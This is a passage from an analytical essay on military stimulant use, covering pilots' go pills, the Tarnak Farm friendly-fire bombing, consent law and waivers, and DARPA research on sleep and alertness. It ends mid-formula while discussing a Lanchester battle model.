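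Air Force pilots based in Europe rarely took the drug. One exception was Captain Marc Garceau, who told Stars and Stripes that he took two pills while flying alone in an F-16 on a 13-hour flight to Florida. He compared the effect to a can or two of Coke. Many pilots on the same deployment decided they didn't need any. Garceau couldn't easily have relied on coffee, because it is awkward to carry in a small cockpit and urinating there is even more awkward.

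The Navy's three uses in two years are harder to explain. Its officials told the Los Angeles Times that naval missions were usually shorter, and one officer said that a long flight lasted six to eight hours. But Air Force fighter sorties in the Gulf War were typically that long too, and more than half of the pilots who replied took the drug during that war. Flying two or three times in a row may explain part of the difference, and so may the need to land on a carrier. The same officer asked whether anyone would want to do that at night on amphetamines. The Navy therefore had its own reason to think that the harm, *h* in the drug game, was higher for its pilots.

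Evidence on other countries is much thinner. Salon (2004) reported that Britain's defence ministry had bought more than 24,000 modafinil tablets since 1998, with the largest orders in 2001 and 2002. The timing matches the war in Afghanistan and the preparations for Iraq, but purchases don't show who took the tablets. At two a day, that many would supply 4,000 soldiers for three days, or about five patients with a sleep disorder for six years. *Subjective Effects of Modafinil in Military Fighter Pilots During Deployment* (2022) provides direct evidence of use in the field, by Dutch fighter pilots in the Middle East.

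### The Tarnak Farm bombing

On the night of 17 April 2002, two American F-16s were flying home from a long patrol over Afghanistan when their pilots saw flashes on the ground near Kandahar. Canadian soldiers were holding a live-fire exercise at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda training camp. Major Harry Schmidt asked permission to fire his cannon. The crew of an airborne radar and control aircraft told him to stand by and later to hold fire. He then declared self-defence and dropped a 500-pound laser-guided bomb, which killed four Canadians and wounded eight.

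Both Schmidt and the flight leader, Major William Umbach, had taken 5 to 10 mg of dextroamphetamine. Air Force doctors had also prescribed them sedatives. In civilian life Umbach flew for United Airlines, according to ABC News' *U.S. Combat Pilots on Speed*, and American rules would have barred him from taking dextroamphetamine there.

The pilots faced up to 64 years in prison on charges of manslaughter and assault, and their lawyers raised the pills early. David Beck, Umbach's lawyer, told a military hearing that the manufacturers had said the drug affected performance and judgement, the Associated Press (2003) reported. Charles Gittins, Schmidt's lawyer, planned to argue that repeated use had impaired the pilots, but said he didn't know whether it had affected what they perceived that night. He conceded that the drug was not central to his case and put more weight on the Air Force's failure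 to tell the pilots about the exercise.

### Did the Air Force pressure the pilots?

The Wichita Eagle's *Pilots, Fearing Court-Martial, Blame Air Force's 'Go Pills'* (2003) reported that one of the lawyers also said the Air Force had pressured the men to take amphetamine. The Air Force denied it, and its safety magazine, Flying Safety, told aircrew that the service did not require go pills "under any circumstance". But Shanker and Duenwald found that a pilot's agreement to carry the pills could be one of many criteria a commander and flight surgeon used to approve him for a mission. Both accounts can therefore be partly true, because a pilot did not have to take the pills but might have lost the flight if he had refused to carry them.

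Other aircrew reported little pressure. Gore and Hermes surveyed 35 F-15E crew members after 111 combat sorties for *Decision Factors Influencing Stimulant Use Among Fighter Aircrew During Combat Operations* (2009). Present or expected fatigue was the most common reason for their decisions about stimulants, while leaders' influence and fear of repercussions mattered least. This is some evidence against widespread coercion, though people who fear repercussions may also be reluctant to report that fear. The survey also covered only crews who were flying, so it would have missed anyone a commander had already taken off the schedule for refusing the drugs.

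Any pressure in the Tarnak Farm case came from the pilots' own commanders. The pilots had no Taliban air force to compete with, and neither the lawyers nor the Air Force mentioned an enemy's use of stimulants.

### What the investigations concluded

An American and a Canadian general jointly led the main investigation. According to Kozaryn (2002), in *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident*, their board found that the pilots caused the bombing by failing to exercise flight discipline and that failings in the pilots' immediate command contributed. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Pentagon's investigation had ruled out stimulants as a factor. The Air Force wanted to keep its go pills, so it had an interest in that conclusion, but the Canadian general had much less reason to protect the drugs.

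Canada's own inquiry, the Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry, placed the main blame on the two pilots and found that the soldiers on the ground had done nothing wrong. Its published summary doesn't mention the drug, but officials redacted parts of the text, so the omission is weak evidence that the board thought the drug was irrelevant.

The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Detailed Findings* attribute the mistake largely to missing information. The pilots' squadron had filtered out airspace notices that might have prevented the bombing, and neither the pilots nor the radar aircraft's crew knew about the firing range. Schmidt expected enemy fire and mistook an infantry exercise for an anti-aircraft weapon. He then did not mark the target properly, so controllers never got the coordinates that might have let them identify it. These errors are enough to explain the bombing without amphetamine, but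 they don't rule out that the drug contributed to his haste.

In a *Toronto Star* article reposted by a forum user, Jump Pilot, the military analyst John Pike discussed a "key finding" in the investigators' report that nobody had properly monitored amphetamine use. A forum copy is poor support for a claim this important. If the claim is accurate, the Air Force broke its own safeguard in this case, whether or not the drug affected the bombing.

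No court-martial tested the lawyers' argument, because Schmidt accepted a hearing before a general instead. In July 2004 the general found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and took $5,672 of his pay. In the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident*, the general says Schmidt used self-defence as a pretext for attacking. Schmidt's lawyers disputed this in their *Appeal of Nonjudicial Punishment* (2004). They covered amphetamine and night-vision goggles together as one of twelve subjects in their written defence, and again put most of the blame on command and control.

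### What one accident can tell us

Both pilots had taken amphetamine, but most pilots doing similar work had too, so their use is only weak evidence that the drug raises the risk of a mistake like Schmidt's. Schultz and Miller's F-16 squadron was flying in the same region at around the same time, and 16 of its 19 pilots (84%) used the drug. Suppose that 84% of pilots take it on a given flight and that it doubles the risk of such a mistake. About 91% of the pilots who made the mistake would then have taken it, compared with 84% if it had no effect. The fact that Schmidt had taken a pill therefore favours a doubled risk over no effect by only about 1.09 to 1. If only half of pilots take the drug on a given flight, the ratio rises to 1.33 to 1, which is still weak evidence.

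Umbach's behaviour doesn't settle the question either. He had taken the same drug, yet just before the attack he said, "Let's just make sure it's not friendlies", so a small dose of amphetamine doesn't make every pilot reckless. But people react differently to the drug, and Umbach wasn't the one who thought he had found a target. Mark Rosekind, a former head of fatigue research at a NASA centre, told the Los Angeles Times that the doses were small but their effect would depend on how much the men had taken in the weeks before.

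It is also unclear what the pilots would have done without the pills. Both had complained about flying at all hours. An exhausted pilot with no stimulant might also have misread the flashes, or might have been too slow to attack, so the drug could have both raised and lowered the chance of the bombing.

The Air Force's statistics are little help in estimating the drug's effect. Its spokeswoman said in 2003 that it had never attributed an accident to stimulants, but researchers would need accident rates for flights with and without the drug. Even then, a simple comparison would overstate the drug's risk, since pilots take it mostly on long night flights, when accidents are more likely anyway. The best comparison would be between flights of similar length and timing, flown by equally tired pilots. Tarnak Farm is a good reason to collect those figures, but one incident can't show how the drug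 affects accident rates.

### Captagon and forces without published rules

Prescriptions, surveys and inquiries document American pilots' use of these drugs. Far fewer records exist for most irregular forces, so it is hard to tell whether commanders issued a drug or fighters bought it themselves.

The best-known recent example is Captagon, a brand of fenethylline, an amphetamine-type stimulant that doctors began using in the 1960s for attention and sleep disorders. Most countries had banned it by the 1980s because it was so addictive. Goodley (2020) writes in *Pharmacological performance enhancement and the military* that fighters of the Islamic State group (ISIS) in Syria took it to stay awake for days, suppress pain and lose their fear. In 2018 a Syrian rebel group fighting ISIS near the Iraqi border found more than 300,000 Captagon pills.

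At two pills a day, the seized pills would supply 1,000 fighters for 150 days. But the US-led coalition valued them at $1.4 million, or nearly $5 each, so they may have been meant for sale. A seizure doesn't show that a commander ordered anyone to take the drug. Better evidence of that would include written orders, distribution records, or consistent accounts from several fighters questioned separately.

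Goodley describes similar drug use by armed groups elsewhere, including the militants who attacked Mumbai in 2008 and took cocaine and steroids during a 60-hour siege. She says such groups use drugs to make up for poor training and equipment, and also to recruit fighters, including children, reward them and keep them dependent. Addiction, which a regular army counts as a harm, gives these groups a means of control. Competition matters here, since a weaker force looks for any advantage over a stronger one. But Goodley doesn't suggest that these groups were responding to Western go pills, and she describes no safety rule that they set aside. On that evidence, their drug use doesn't meet the test for a race overriding safety, even though they took far less care than any air force.

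Regular armies can also lose control of the drugs they issue. Goodley cites a 1971 US government report that American forces in Vietnam received 225 million stimulant tablets, mostly dextroamphetamine, between 1966 and 1969. Even if troop numbers had stayed at their peak of about 540,000, that would be more than 100 tablets per person each year. This official supply figure is much firmer evidence that the authorities issued drugs than a cache of Captagon is. It doesn't show how many tablets soldiers took, and it excludes the marijuana, heroin and other drugs that many of them obtained privately.

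The same distinction matters for reports from the wars fought since 2022. Each side has an incentive to describe enemy soldiers as drugged, because the claim makes them seem less brave and their commanders more brutal. A pill found in a prisoner's pocket may have come from a medic, a dealer or, as with Heinrich Böll's Pervitin, a relative.

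## Ethics reviews and the law of consent

The US Navy's consent form for Dexedrine lets pilots refuse the drug without punishment, but they can be kept off the mission if they do. In *Enhanced Warfighters*, Lin, Mehlman and Abney (2013) find it hard to imagine that pilots who have worked so hard to fly would refuse on those terms. If they are right, the rule that stimulant use is voluntary protects pilots much less than it seems to.

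### Can someone under orders refuse a drug?

The Gulf War survey showed that many pilots don't take the tablets, which is some reason to think the doubts of Lin and colleagues are too strong. But a pilot can sign the form, carry the tablets and never take one, and the survey figures don't show what happened to anyone who refused to sign.

Goodley, a British Army officer, writes that soldiers may also feel pressure to consent because they fear for their careers or feel guilty about leaving more of the burden to their colleagues. This pressure may be especially strong for a bomb-disposal expert, because the mission depends on that one person. Secrecy also weakens consent, since people can't weigh risks that nobody is allowed to describe. Britain vaccinated troops against anthrax, plague and whooping cough for the 1991 Gulf War, but classified the programme to keep Iraq from learning about it.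 Many soldiers did not know which vaccines they had received.

Some of the pressure comes from soldiers themselves. Special forces troops reportedly will do almost anything to gain an advantage. Bioethicists generally accept choices made under this kind of internal pressure, because otherwise a desperate cancer patient could never validly consent to harsh chemotherapy. Lin and colleagues reply that someone should still check the risks these soldiers are willing to take.

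Another response is to give up on consent. Michael Gross, an ethicist whose work Lin and colleagues discuss, argues that civilians who refuse a vaccine mainly risk their own lives, but soldiers who refuse one can cripple their unit. He also asks why a commander may send soldiers into gunfire but not expose them to a similar medical risk. FitzPatrick and Zwanziger suggest warning recruits about experimental drugs and treating enlistment as consent. Lin and colleagues object that this would set no limit on the danger. Recruits know they could die in combat, but that doesn't entitle a commander to order a suicide mission.

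Gross's argument is much weaker for stimulants than for vaccines, because a tired pilot can usually sleep or hand the flight to somebody else, while an unvaccinated soldier stays vulnerable for the whole campaign. The hard case is a pilot already alone in the air, whom no commander can force to take a tablet.

Goodley also considers "occupational consent", under which people may refuse a treatment but then can't do the job. British surgeons, for example, need a hepatitis B vaccination for some procedures. The Navy's form applies much the same rule to each mission. Goodley thinks performance-enhancing drugs would probably not qualify under British health and safety law. The arrangement is easiest to defend when a refusal would endanger others and neither rest nor extra crew would solve the problem.

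### The case for issuing the drugs

Going without a stimulant can also kill, because fatigue leads to accidents, as the position paper *Fatigue countermeasures in aviation* (2009) notes. Goodley adds that prolonged sleep loss can impair moral judgement, and asks whether a military might even have a duty to enhance exhausted soldiers who must make life-and-death decisions.

*Human Performance Enhancement* (2018), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts the case more strongly, arguing that US leaders have a duty to consider anything that could save soldiers' lives and that much of the Army's hesitation is "social squeamishness". It also warns that official caution doesn't stop people from trying to enhance themselves. In a 2015 survey, 32% of service members used dietary supplements, which shops on military bases sell without medical supervision.

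Lin and colleagues suggest comparing the risk of taking a drug with the risk of going without it. In their example, a drug with a 20% chance of causing serious harm is acceptable if it reduces the chance of a comparable injury by 30%. This works only if both figures are percentage points. Suppose a mission carries a 40% chance of serious injury. A drug that lowers this to 10% removes 30 points of risk and adds 20, a net reduction of 10 points. If the drug instead lowers the chance by 30% in relative terms, from 40% to 28%, it removes 12 points and adds 20, a net increase of 8.

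For go pills, the numbers are far smaller and harder to measure. Suppose fatigue would cause a crash on one long flight in 10,000, and a tablet would prevent half of those crashes. The tablet would save one aircraft every 20,000 flights, so to reduce the overall risk it would have to cause comparable disasters less often than that. A trial with a few dozen pilots can't detect a harm that rare. If a nap would prevent the same crashes, the tablet has no safety benefit to offset its risks.

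Russo (2007), in *Recommendations for the ethical use of pharmacologic fatigue countermeasures*, proposed limits for US forces that take account of such alternatives. Russo was a colonel at the Army's aeromedical research laboratory. CNAS lists his four conditions:

- The soldier has given informed consent.
- The drug is safe for the planned operation.
- The dose and use match the drug's intended function.
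- The force has fully explored alternatives to drugs.

Russo thought troop transport pilots would rarely qualify, because they could sleep more or swap with a rested colleague. The F-16 squadron of 2002 is a harder case, because it may have met the condition on consent but failed the one on alternatives, since better planning might have reduced its pilots' fatigue.

Hilary Jaeger warned in a paper on alertness drugs, which Lin and colleagues cite, that commanders can easily mistake convenience for necessity. Even careful people disagree about which is which. Russo thought it would be wrong to give soldiers an appetite suppressant to save the trouble of supplying meals, but acceptable if they unexpectedly ran out of food. Lin and colleagues reply that soldiers might be better off not having to carry rations.

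### The case against most enhancements

One objection is that commanders may cancel out the safety gain by assigning longer or riskier missions. If a drug makes a 12-hour flight as safe as an 8-hour one, crews are no safer once planners schedule 16-hour flights. Participants at an April 2023 conference on "super soldiers" worried that enhanced soldiers would get more dangerous missions than their colleagues, according to Brown's summary, *The Ethical and Legal Significance of Super Soldiers*. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law organised the conference with two partners.

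Some participants also argued that informed consent is impossible for certain enhancements, because nobody can know what life will be like afterwards. Others worried about removing an enhancement when a soldier leaves the military. Taking out a brain implant, for example, might damage the soldier's memory or change their personality.

Drugs that affect moral judgement raise a different problem. Propranolol, a heart drug, may weaken the emotional force of traumatic memories and so help prevent post-traumatic stress. Goodley accepts that this could spare soldiers great suffering, but fears that people who felt nothing about what they had done would take greater risks and fail to learn from the experience.

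These objections are strongest against permanent changes and drugs that dull emotion. A pilot can try a go pill on the ground, and its direct effects wear off within a day or two. But the concern about longer missions applies fully to stimulants. Consent forms don't address it, because a pilot who agrees to take a tablet has no say in how long the next flight will be.

### What the reviews recommend

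| Review | Written for | Conditions for use | View of a rival's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | The Greenwall Foundation, which funded it | Nine tests, including military necessity and benefits greater than the risks | Rivals will copy an enhancement and reduce the advantage |
| CNAS | The US Army | Voluntary use, with each treatment judged on its risks and benefits | Forces normally seek an advantage over adversaries |
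| Goodley | Policymakers, especially in Britain | Emergencies, exceptional missions and restoration | Forces should understand what a drug does for an adversary |
| Brown | A conference with US Air Force research funding | Minimal harm, and reversible methods where possible | Participants disagreed |

The Penn conference dealt most directly with rivalry. Participants debated whether the United States would be justified in pursuing enhancement research and testing if a country with lower ethical standards, such as China or Russia, pushed ahead, but they reached no agreement. Conference rules prevented Brown from attributing remarks, and the summary does not record how many people took each side or what they knew about either country's programmes. Some participants would have relaxed research standards if a nation's existence were under imminent threat. That exception depends on the level of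 danger rather than on the enemy's use of drugs.

Lin and colleagues count benefits to the state as well as to the soldier, and suggest that almost any risk could be acceptable in some circumstance. They do not offer a rival's enhancement programme as a reason to lower standards, but a government could use their framework to justify a more dangerous drug by arguing that a rival had raised the stakes. Their expectation that enhancements will spread is a good answer to this argument, because a government that accepts a large risk to gain a lead should count the benefits of that lead only for the months or years before others catch up.

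CNAS wants the Army to be bolder, but it names no foreign drug programme that the United States has to match. It bases its case on survival and the general value of an advantage. In the drug game, this argument depends on *a* and *b*, and it would hold even if every adversary abstained.

Goodley's conditions limit ordinary go pills mainly through her warning against routine use and poor planning. She permits drugs that restore degraded soldiers to their previous performance, which describes nearly all military stimulant use. She would also allow a drug in two narrower cases, an unplanned emergency, such as when casualties suddenly overwhelm a tired surgeon, and a mission of exceptional strategic importance. Her example of such a mission is the RAF's bombing of the Port Stanley runway during the 1982 Falklands War, a 16-hour round trip of nearly 8,000 miles. The pilots took the sedative temazepam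 to sleep beforehand.

Goodley also assumes that regulators have already accepted the drug as safe. This lets her focus on consent and the laws of war, but it leaves out most of *h*, the harm to a force's own people. Her conclusions are therefore little help to an official deciding how much medical risk to accept because a rival has accepted it.

There is little sign that these reviews changed what armed forces do. The Navy's 2000 guide required consent, medical supervision and rest before drugs, seven years before Russo published his conditions. Lin and colleagues proposed that an independent panel of lawyers and ethicists with security clearances review enhancement experiments, research programmes and, where military necessity allowed, use in the field. CNAS asked for a high-level Army policy review. In 2025 the Congressional Research Service still found no department-wide Defense Department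 policy on aircrew stimulants.

Calls for faster adoption also seem to have had little effect. In 2018 CNAS reported that the Army was reviewing modafinil, and that a 2015 Army guide had said Army and Navy approval was expected soon. Ten years after that guide, the Congressional Research Service still listed the drug only for the Air Force, so there is no sign that either service was rushing to keep up with others.

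### Why drug approval affects the right to refuse

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each drug for particular uses, but doctors may legally prescribe it for others, which is called off-label use. CNAS cites estimates that off-label use accounts for 20 to 60% of all American prescriptions and as many as 90% of those for modafinil. The FDA has no procedure for approving a drug purely to enhance healthy people, so a pilot who takes dextroamphetamine to counter fatigue is using it off-label.

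That status affects what a commander can order. According to Lin and colleagues, US forces may make a drug compulsory if the FDA has approved it for the intended purpose. Otherwise they need each person's informed consent or a presidential waiver. A 1998 statute applies this requirement to experimental drugs and to approved drugs used for an unapproved purpose. The pilot's signature on the Dexedrine form therefore seems to be a legal requirement as well as good practice.

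The lack of an approval route for enhancement hinders research, as CNAS says, but it also protects service members' right to refuse. If the FDA approved a stimulant for fatigue in combat, the statute would no longer require consent, and only the services' own rules would stop a commander from ordering pilots to take it.

For example, the Defense Department began compulsory anthrax vaccination in 1997 and court-martialled people who refused. It argued that the FDA had found the vaccine safe and effective against inhaled anthrax, although Lin and colleagues write elsewhere in their study that the agency had not approved it for that use. In each case the department asked the judge to decide whether the order was lawful and to exclude evidence about the vaccine's safety. By 2001 it had won every such challenge in the military courts, so soldiers who refused could not put their doubts about the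 vaccine's safety to a jury.

### Pyridostigmine bromide in the Gulf War

The US military openly set consent aside in the Gulf War. In 1990 it feared that Iraq would use chemical and biological weapons, so it wanted troops to take pyridostigmine bromide, a tablet that offers some protection against nerve agents, and to receive a botulism vaccine. The FDA had approved the tablet only for myasthenia gravis, a muscle-weakening disease, and had not approved the vaccine for any use. The Defense Department argued that it could not feasibly obtain consent from every soldier in wartime.

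The FDA responded with an interim rule that let its commissioner waive consent under five conditions:

1. The military needed the drug for an operation involving combat or the immediate threat of combat.
2. Letting individuals refuse would endanger national security and the interests of the troops.
3. Obtaining consent was not feasible.
4. No satisfactory alternative existed.
5. An ethics board had approved the request.

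A service member challenged the rule in *Doe v. Sullivan*, and in 1991 a federal court held that it was constitutional and within the FDA's authority.

Anthony Swofford, a Marine who wrote a book about his war, recalled a staff sergeant telling the platoon that they would take a pill at each of three daily formations. The sergeant asked whether they wanted to live or die. Swofford also remembered swallowing many more than the 21 tablets prescribed for the week because he thought more pills meant more protection. One man's account can't show how common this was, but it suggests that waiving consent did not guarantee that troops took the prescribed dose.

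Ethicists still argue about whether this was an experiment on soldiers. *Enhancing the Fighting Force*, by Catherine and George Annas, contends that any use of an experimental product is an experiment, whatever the commander intends. Other writers reply that commanders were trying to protect their troops, not to gain knowledge. Lin and colleagues point out that the tablet was an approved drug used off-label, and that civilian doctors prescribe drugs this way every day. But they also see a danger in judging by intent, since a military could then escape the rules on research by declaring good intentions.

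The waiver passes the first three questions of the test for whether a race overrode safety, at least if "a rival's use" is read broadly. The consent rule was already in place, and American officials loosened it because they feared Iraqi weapons. But pyridostigmine was a defence against those weapons. Iraqi troops were not gaining an edge from the drug that Americans had to match. Unlike the need for go pills, the need for these tablets would have ended if Iraq had verifiably given up its chemical and biological weapons. The case therefore isn't an enhancement race, but it is good evidence that a government under threat will set medical consent aside when it believes lives depend on doing so.

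Congress then made consent harder to waive. It kept the waiver power, but the 1998 statute gave the decision to the president, which made one elected official answerable for it. An executive order and a final FDA rule followed in 1999. Under the order, the president must determine in writing that obtaining consent is not feasible, is against the service member's interests or is not in the interests of national security.

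### Testing LSD on servicemen

An older scandal more closely resembles a race between rival powers. From 1952 to 1975 the US Army tested nerve agents, antidotes, irritants and mind-altering chemicals on 7,120 service personnel without their informed consent. In the 1950s and 1960s the Defense Department and the CIA also gave servicemen LSD and another hallucinogen without asking them. Many of these experiments were part of a programme called MKULTRA, which, according to Lin and colleagues, was meant to offset reported Soviet and Chinese progress in brainwashing.

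Officials therefore knew of a rival's supposed lead and ignored a clear safety norm. The Nuremberg Code, which judges wrote after the trial of Nazi doctors, had already made consent a basic requirement for experiments on people. This case fits the test better than any in the history of stimulants.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the experiments were not meant to improve the performance of the men who took the drugs. Second, the reported Soviet and Chinese lead explains why officials wanted the research but not why they failed to ask for volunteers, since rivalry could have led to the same programme with consent. Officials may have thought that warning the subjects would spoil the results, or simply found it easier not to ask.

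The rules for research are now much stricter. Unit officers and senior sergeants must leave the room while researchers recruit their subordinates, and the Army sends most studies through two ethics boards. Lin and colleagues still see a weakness, because commanders choose the members of military boards. Some participants at the Penn conference wanted emergency guidelines for classified research on enhancement, but others strongly opposed the idea.

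### Which restraints bind

The ethics reviews are the easiest of these restraints to ignore, because a commander who disregards Russo's conditions or Goodley's scenarios breaks no law unless a regulation contains the same rule.

Prescription law is a firmer check. Dextroamphetamine is tightly controlled in the United States, and using it without a prescription is illegal, so a squadron can't lawfully obtain it unless a doctor agrees. Annas and Annas want to strengthen this check by ensuring that nobody can order a military doctor to prescribe an enhancement.

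Military doctors have divided loyalties. Goodley explains that British military doctors must obey lawful orders but also answer to the General Medical Council, which regulates all the country's doctors. A doctor who objects has some professional backing and can stop the supply of drugs. During the Gulf War, flight surgeons at one location did this for slower aircraft with several crew members. But this check depends on the doctor's caution, and some doctors, like Roland Winfield in the wartime RAF, have been keen advocates of the drugs.

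Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person may escape responsibility for a crime if involuntary intoxication destroyed their ability to control their conduct. Goodley argues that the state would still have to answer for what its soldier did, which gives governments a reason to avoid drugs that strong. A supervised dose of 5 or 10 mg of dextroamphetamine is very unlikely to destroy a soldier's self-control, so this rule does little to restrict the use of ordinary go pills.

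The American consent statute is the strongest of these restraints, but the president can waive it. A president who believed that a drug gave a rival a decisive advantage might cite national security to do so. The interim rule of 1990 would not have allowed a waiver based on fear of falling behind in a long peacetime competition, because it covered only operations that involved combat or the immediate threat of it.

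## Research programmes and claims about rivals

Most research on keeping soldiers awake happens in peacetime, when nobody can cite an immediate threat of combat as a justification. Fear of a rival could still lead officials to start a programme, spend more on it or drop the usual limits on experiments, but only dropping those limits would count as competition overriding safety.

The main American sponsor is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. *Sleeping for Success* (Pava, 2022) gives its mission as to "prevent and impose technological surprise". This requires DARPA to guess what rivals are working on and develop new technology before they do. Rivalry is therefore part of the agency's purpose, but the mission doesn't show how much rivalry shaped any particular project on sleep.

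### Seven days without sleep

In June 2001 DARPA asked researchers for ways to stop sleep loss from damaging mental performance, with a nominal target of seven days awake. Its notice, *Continuous Assisted Performance (CAPS)* (2001), promised "operational dominance" and said that soldiers who didn't need sleep could disrupt the enemy's rhythm, make small forces more effective and shorten wars. The notice names no foreign programme. In the drug game, DARPA was seeking *b*, the advantage over an enemy, whatever rivals were doing about sleep.

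DARPA later gave more ordinary reasons. Its *Preventing Sleep Deprivation* describes pilots who fly for 30 hours or more, rescue missions of 48 to 72 hours, and ground troops who fight for weeks on three hours of sleep a night. The agency's researchers studied a cocoa compound and migrating birds, which fly for long periods without sleep and show no obvious ill effects. A team at Columbia University tried magnetic pulses to the head and, according to the review *Non-invasive brain stimulation and neuroenhancement*, countered some of the effects of sleep loss on working memory.

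The programme also included ampakines, a new class of drug that the agency hoped could replace the stimulants pilots were already taking. So at least part of the research was meant to reduce *h*, the harm to a force's own people.

### CX717 in monkeys and in people

Ampakines amplify the effect of glutamate, the brain's main excitatory messenger. Glutamate opens channels in the receiving nerve cell, and an ampakine makes the resulting current stronger or longer. The ampakine that attracted most attention was CX717, from the Californian company Cortex Pharmaceuticals.

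Porrino, Daunais and colleagues (2005), in *Facilitation of Task Performance and Removal of the Effects of Sleep Deprivation*, tested CX717 on 11 rhesus monkeys. Each monkey saw a picture, waited up to 30 seconds, and then had to pick it out of a group of two to six. Before some sessions, the researchers kept nine of the monkeys awake for 30 to 36 hours with videos, music, treats and gentle shaking of the cage.

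| Condition | Correct without the drug | Correct with CX717 |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 74.9% | 90.5% |
| Sleep-deprived | 62.7% | 84.5% |

Sleep-deprived monkeys on the drug did better than rested monkeys without it. Sleep loss still lowered performance by 6 percentage points with the drug, compared with about 12 without it, so the result is not quite the "removal" of the effects of sleep loss that the paper's title claims. One of the five authors also worked for Cortex.

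The first human results sounded just as good. In May 2005 Cortex announced that CX717 had improved wakefulness and performance in men who stayed up for 27 hours at the University of Surrey. It then announced that DARPA would pay a military research organisation to run a larger trial, according to DefenceTalk's *DARPA to Sponsor Evaluation of the Ampakine CX717*. Cortex hoped to sell a product to civilians with excessive daytime sleepiness, so it had a commercial reason to be upbeat.

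The published results were much weaker. *Acute sleep deprivation* (Boyle, Stanley and colleagues, 2011) describes the Surrey trial, in which 16 healthy men each took a placebo and three different doses on separate occasions. The planned analyses found no consistent improvement at any dose. An exploratory analysis found better performance on attention tasks at 1,000 mg, but that dose also reduced deep sleep the next time the men went to bed.

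The larger trial has the same design as the one DARPA agreed to fund. *Ampakine (CX717) effects on performance and alertness during simulated night shift work* (2007) describes 48 volunteers who worked four simulated night shifts, with only four hours in bed after each. Groups of 12 took 200, 400 or 1,000 mg or a placebo shortly before the shift, and neither they nor the researchers knew which. Everyone got worse over the nights, and no dose reversed the decline. Deep sleep fell in this trial too.

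Groups of 12 can easily miss a modest benefit, but an effect as large as the one in monkeys would almost certainly have shown up. The monkeys had missed a single night of sleep and got an injection ten minutes before a test. The volunteers took a capsule or tablet up to nine hours before their last test of the shift and had several nights of short sleep, which is closer to what soldiers face. Either difference might explain the disappointing result, as might a difference between the species.

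By 2007, a well-designed trial had made it look very unlikely that a country with a competent drug company would soon produce soldiers who thought better without sleep than their enemies did with it. An official who had stopped reading in 2005 could have concluded that any such country would. The agency ran the trial as an ordinary placebo-controlled study on volunteers, apparently without relaxing safety rules.

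### From staying awake to sleeping better

DARPA's recent programmes are more cautious about drugs than the 2001 notice was. *AWARE* describes a planned drug that becomes active only in certain kinds of light, so that a device could switch alertness on for a limited time. The aim is to avoid the anxiety, irritability, euphoria and lingering sleeplessness that existing stimulants can cause, and to make the drug less addictive.

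Another programme, RESTORE, aims to get more benefit from short sleep. Gimlett (2025) introduced it to possible contractors in March 2025 in *DARPA Overview*, and its manager, Greg Witkop, set out the rules. Proposals may not require new drugs, rely on existing drugs that disrupt sleep or carry a risk of dependence, or include treatments that would need safety studies before human testing. Contractors have 24 months to improve performance by 25% on tests of attention, task switching and processing speed in people restricted to three hours of sleep. Playing sounds timed to the brain's slow waves had so far produced a gain of about 5%.

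One of Witkop's slides sums up the period since 2003 as "20+ years - No solution". A programme manager asking for new work has a reason to play down earlier work, but the assessment is still striking because the same agency had aimed for seven days without sleep.

In June 2026 DARPA asked small companies for a wearable device that would use sound or light to deepen sleep. Its *Engineering Sleep for Cognitive Performance* sets a target of 15%, again measured against a sham treatment. A local ethics board must approve the human study, and a second office then reviews it. A company that starts from the first phase will deliver its final report in month 33, so the results can't arrive before 2029. DARPA could have chosen a much faster timetable if it had feared an imminent Chinese breakthrough in sleep technology.

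### Electrical brain stimulation

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current through electrodes on the scalp to make nearby nerve cells slightly more or less likely to fire. Researchers at the US Air Force, an early enthusiast, reported in 2013 that 30 minutes of stimulation improved trainees' performance on visual searches by 25% compared with controls, according to the review *Neurotechnology for enhancing human operation of robotic and semi-autonomous systems*. *Current Status, Challenges, and Possible Solutions of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interface* describes a later Air Force trial in which people had to manage four tasks on one screen. The ten who received the current did about 30% better than those who did not.

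Gains that large would interest commanders, but ten people are too few to show how big the benefit really is, because small trials tend to reach statistical significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect. In a later paper, *Military applications of transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) for enhanced multitasking performance*, Nadler, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found the method promising but its outcomes variable. In *Limitations associated with transcranial direct current stimulation for enhancement*, Duffy, Feltman and colleagues (2024) described earlier results as mixed and said researchers had done little to check for side effects. Duffy's team ran a double-blind trial on active-duty soldiers to look for harmful effects on mood, sleepiness and thinking as well as benefits.

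A second method stimulates the vagus nerve, which runs from the brain through the neck. In *Cervical transcutaneous vagal nerve stimulation (ctVNS) improves human cognitive performance*, McIntire, McKinley and colleagues (2021) kept 40 people awake for 34 hours and gave half real stimulation and half a sham. Those who received real stimulation were more alert, multitasked better and felt less tired. This is the most encouraging military result for a non-drug treatment, though it covers a single period of sleep loss.

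Other armed forces have begun testing the idea in more realistic conditions. In the Netherlands, *Effects of cervical transcutaneous Vagus Nerve Stimulation (ctVNS) on military cognitive performance* (Bottenheft, Fonken and colleagues, 2025) added a close-quarters battle in virtual reality to the usual tests of reaction and self-control. *The effect of transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation on vigilance*, a 2026 trial, tested stimulation of the nerve's branch in the ear in a military exercise with sleep loss. The researchers still called the evidence on sleep-deprived healthy people scarce.

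Allies are doing much of this work together. Van der Groen, Rafique and colleagues (2025) wrote their review of the field, *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing military performance*, from defence laboratories in Australia, Britain and the United States. As with Benzedrine, electrical stimulation may be spreading more through shared research than through fear of an enemy's version.

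### JASON's estimate of a sleep advantage

The Pentagon asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, to judge whether adversaries could threaten national security by improving human performance. Williams (2008) reported the group's conclusions in *Human Performance*.

The group started from Lanchester's model of battle, published in 1916, in which each side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers and effectiveness. If side A wins with light casualties, the share of its troops that it loses is about

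½ × (*k*<sub>B</sub> / *k*<sub>A</sub>) × (*B*² / *A*²),

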